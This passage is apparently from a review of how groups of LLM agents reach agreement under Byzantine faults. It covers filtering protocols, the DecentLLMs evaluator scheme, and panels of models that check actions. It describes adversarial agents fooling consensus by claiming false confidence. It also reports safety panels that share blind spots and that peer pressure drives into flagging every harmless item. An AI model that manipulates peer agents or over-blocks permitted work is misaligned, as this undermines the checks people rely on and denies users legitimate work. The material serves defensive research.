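| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The filter's advantage is too large and consistent to be noise, even though ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72% and the unfiltered results vary a good deal. With six Byzantine agents, the unfiltered groups failed in every run, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

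In classical theory, 15 honest agents can reach agreement alongside up to seven Byzantine ones if they use a suitable algorithm. The unfiltered agents failed well below this limit because a prompt is not such an algorithm. The filtered agents still succeeded above it, which Anand and Pappas attribute to the weakness of the attack. The Byzantine agents didn't know about the filter and made extreme proposals, which it removes.

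The filter seems to produce much of the agreement. When Anand and Pappas set f to 6 even though there were no Byzantine agents, success rose from 60% to 100%. That setting removes 12 proposals, so each agent sees at most three of the original 15 and has little to disagree about. Any common number also counted as success, so agents that always answered "25" would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore tests agreement but not validity.

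### When agents hear only their neighbours

In many networks, agents exchange messages with only some of the others. The best-known filter for this case is W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), which LeBlanc and colleagues described in 2013. Each agent removes up to f numbers above its own and up to f below it, then takes a weighted average of its own number and those that remain. With the same seven proposals, an agent that holds 20 would drop 48 and 49 but no low numbers, because none is lower than its own. With equal weights, it would move to 23.2.

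Filtering works only if the network has enough connections. Otherwise, two clusters could each filter out everything the other sends and settle on different numbers. Theorists therefore require a network to be r-robust, which means that for any two non-overlapping sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that set. Anand and Pappas tested a densely connected network that satisfies a similar condition for up to four Byzantine agents. Agents without the filter already did well on that network, so the filter added little.

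### Filtering answers instead of numbers

Written answers have no numerical order, so a filter needs another way to rank them. The CP-WBFT system gives more weight to answers from more confident agents, though a dishonest agent can claim to be certain. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports exceptional performance for CP-WBFT under extreme Byzantine conditions.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which the recipients score the answers. Each agent answers a question, then scores its own answer and its neighbours' between 0 and 1. It discards up to F of the neighbours' answers that score below its own, starting with the worst, and uses the rest to revise its answer. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

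In most of the tests, four of the seven agents ran on a strong model, two were honest but weaker, and one was an adversary. The test with GPT-5.6 Sol had four strong agents and three adversaries. The adversaries sent a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence. The table shows how accurate the strong agents were before and after the exchange when every agent could talk to every other agent.

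| Strong model | Questions | With CP-WBFT | With SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | School mathematics | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| GPT-5 | Common sense | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | School mathematics | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Competition mathematics | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Competition mathematics | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Lee and colleagues designed the attack to exploit CP-WBFT, so the comparison mainly shows that a group shouldn't trust the confidence its members report. Using a strong model doesn't solve this problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol also lost almost all its accuracy.

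SAC prevented most of the damage, but in the last test the agents would have done better without discussion. The four honest agents started with every answer right and the three adversaries with every answer wrong, so a program that accepted any answer with four votes would have scored 100%. The agents scored 93% after six rounds of SAC.

Three adversaries among seven agents is also more than Byzantine consensus can tolerate without signatures. SAC can be tested there because its guarantee is weaker. Lee and colleagues prove that each answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scored answer from a reliable agent, but they don't prove that the honest agents end up with the same answer. The protection also depends on the agents' judgement, because an overconfident agent can discard correct answers and keep its own mistake.

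### The time lost to faulty leaders

In PBFT, a faulty leader delays the group until it times out and changes leader. The delay is longer with language models, because every new attempt requires more slow calls to the models. Jo and Park simulated two leader-based designs in the worst case, where one Byzantine leader follows another. One design gives each leader up to three rounds of debate before the group replaces it, and the other changes the leader every round. In both, the delay grew almost in proportion to the number of Byzantine agents.

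In their own system, DecentLLMs, some models ("workers") write answers and others ("evaluators") score them. It has no leader and took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were Byzantine. The workers all answer at the same time, so one bad worker doesn't force the group to start again. But the time limit for answers has to be generous because some models are slower than others.

Dishonest evaluators can give full marks to a bad answer and zero to good ones, so DecentLLMs combines the scores using the geometric median. Each evaluator marks an answer on five criteria, which makes its score a point in five dimensions. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points. In one example, eight honest evaluators gave the best answer an average of 88.8 out of 100, and a Byzantine one gave it zero. The zero lowered the ordinary average to 78.9,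 but the geometric median was 88.2.

On that question, the system chose an honest worker's answer when there were eight honest evaluators and up to six Byzantine ones. With seven Byzantine evaluators, it chose the Byzantine worker's answer, even though most evaluators were still honest. A dishonest minority can't move a geometric median arbitrarily far, but even a modest shift can change which answer ranks first. Honest evaluators also made mistakes, which helped give one wrong answer a combined score of 83.0 and one correct answer only 55.6.

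On 100 difficult questions, DecentLLMs was right 71 times, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's answer and 50 for a majority vote. Jo and Park didn't run those votes but assumed that the leader would propose an answer ranked about a third of the way or halfway down the list, so the comparison shows how much accuracy could be lost with a mediocre leader rather than a typical one.

### Stronger models

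Some of the failures to agree on a number may be due to the small size of the models tested. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) tested groups whose members had reasons to prefer different outcomes. Groups of open models agreed only if members could message everyone or a majority favoured one outcome from the start. Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents agreed even when members could message only their neighbours, because they told them more about what others were doing. Without messages, these groups could still agree by following the majority, but they never did so in a network of tight clusters with few links between them. Groups typically either agreed by round 30 or got stuck.

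Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, ran six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two staffing problems, with no Byzantine agents. In the first, each of four agents knew one fact, and the group had to combine them to work out how many workers it needed in three roles. In the second, six agents also had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. After ten rounds, a run succeeded if the group's median was within one worker of the right answer in every role and the members' own estimates differed by at most one. These are the successes when agents explained their estimates to each other:

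| Model | Combining facts | Reconciling facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

So a model that always succeeds on one task can nearly always fail on another. The 40 runs are five repeats of eight problems, so they are weaker evidence than 40 separate problems would be. Success also depends on what the agents tell each other. When they exchanged only numbers, 8 of 240 runs of the first task succeeded.

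Gao told the agents that the median would be the decision and never asked them to agree. Judged by the median, the second task went better than the table suggests. The median was right in 164 of 240 runs, including 72 in which the agents still disagreed.

In a further experiment, losing a member did little harm unless the departure was announced. Groups succeeded in 43 of 48 runs when nobody left, in 41 when a member who had explained its estimates left without notice, and in 32 when the departure was announced. Each setting ran only once per problem, so the drop to 32 may not be repeatable.

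Groups that work on real tasks also fail by agreeing too soon. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found premature consensus in 1,913 records of agents at work, and found groups that kept switching or splitting between answers in 834. Timeouts are the main failure in the number game partly because any honest agent's starting number is acceptable, so agents lose nothing by agreeing before they have checked anything.

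### Approval by several models

The timeouts in these games don't predict how often an agent that counts approvals would stall, because such an agent doesn't need its advisors to converge. Two experiments resemble its situation more closely.

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested a unanimous rule. They formed every possible panel of one to six members from the six open models that were best at writing database queries. Each panel judged 492 queries and accepted one only if every member called it correct. They determined which queries were correct by running them on ten databases and comparing the results with those of a human-written query.

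Adding a member to a panel that requires unanimity can never make it accept more queries, whether correct or wrong. In the experiment, the best pairs and trios accepted nearly all the correct queries, but could still accept more than half of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but also rejected noticeably more correct ones. Panels with weaker models tended to do worse.

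*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on actions that an agent proposes, such as deleting a database. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. Combining one of those models with a set of fixed text-matching rules reduced the share missed to 1.3%. This fits the evidence that models share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found shared errors among highly accurate models from different companies.

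Neither experiment measures how often an agent would stall because an approver failed to respond. Ullah and Serwadda's panels had no silent or dishonest members, and Yang included only actions on which every model had given a verdict.

Advisors that influence each other can block an agent even if they all answer. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six models judged whether material was harmful, and a majority decided. Without messages from peers, the majority raised fewer false alarms than the average model. When the models first saw a message from their peers giving the wrong label, the majority flagged every harmless item in all six test sets, and the average model's false-alarm rate rose from 56.5% to 87.5%.
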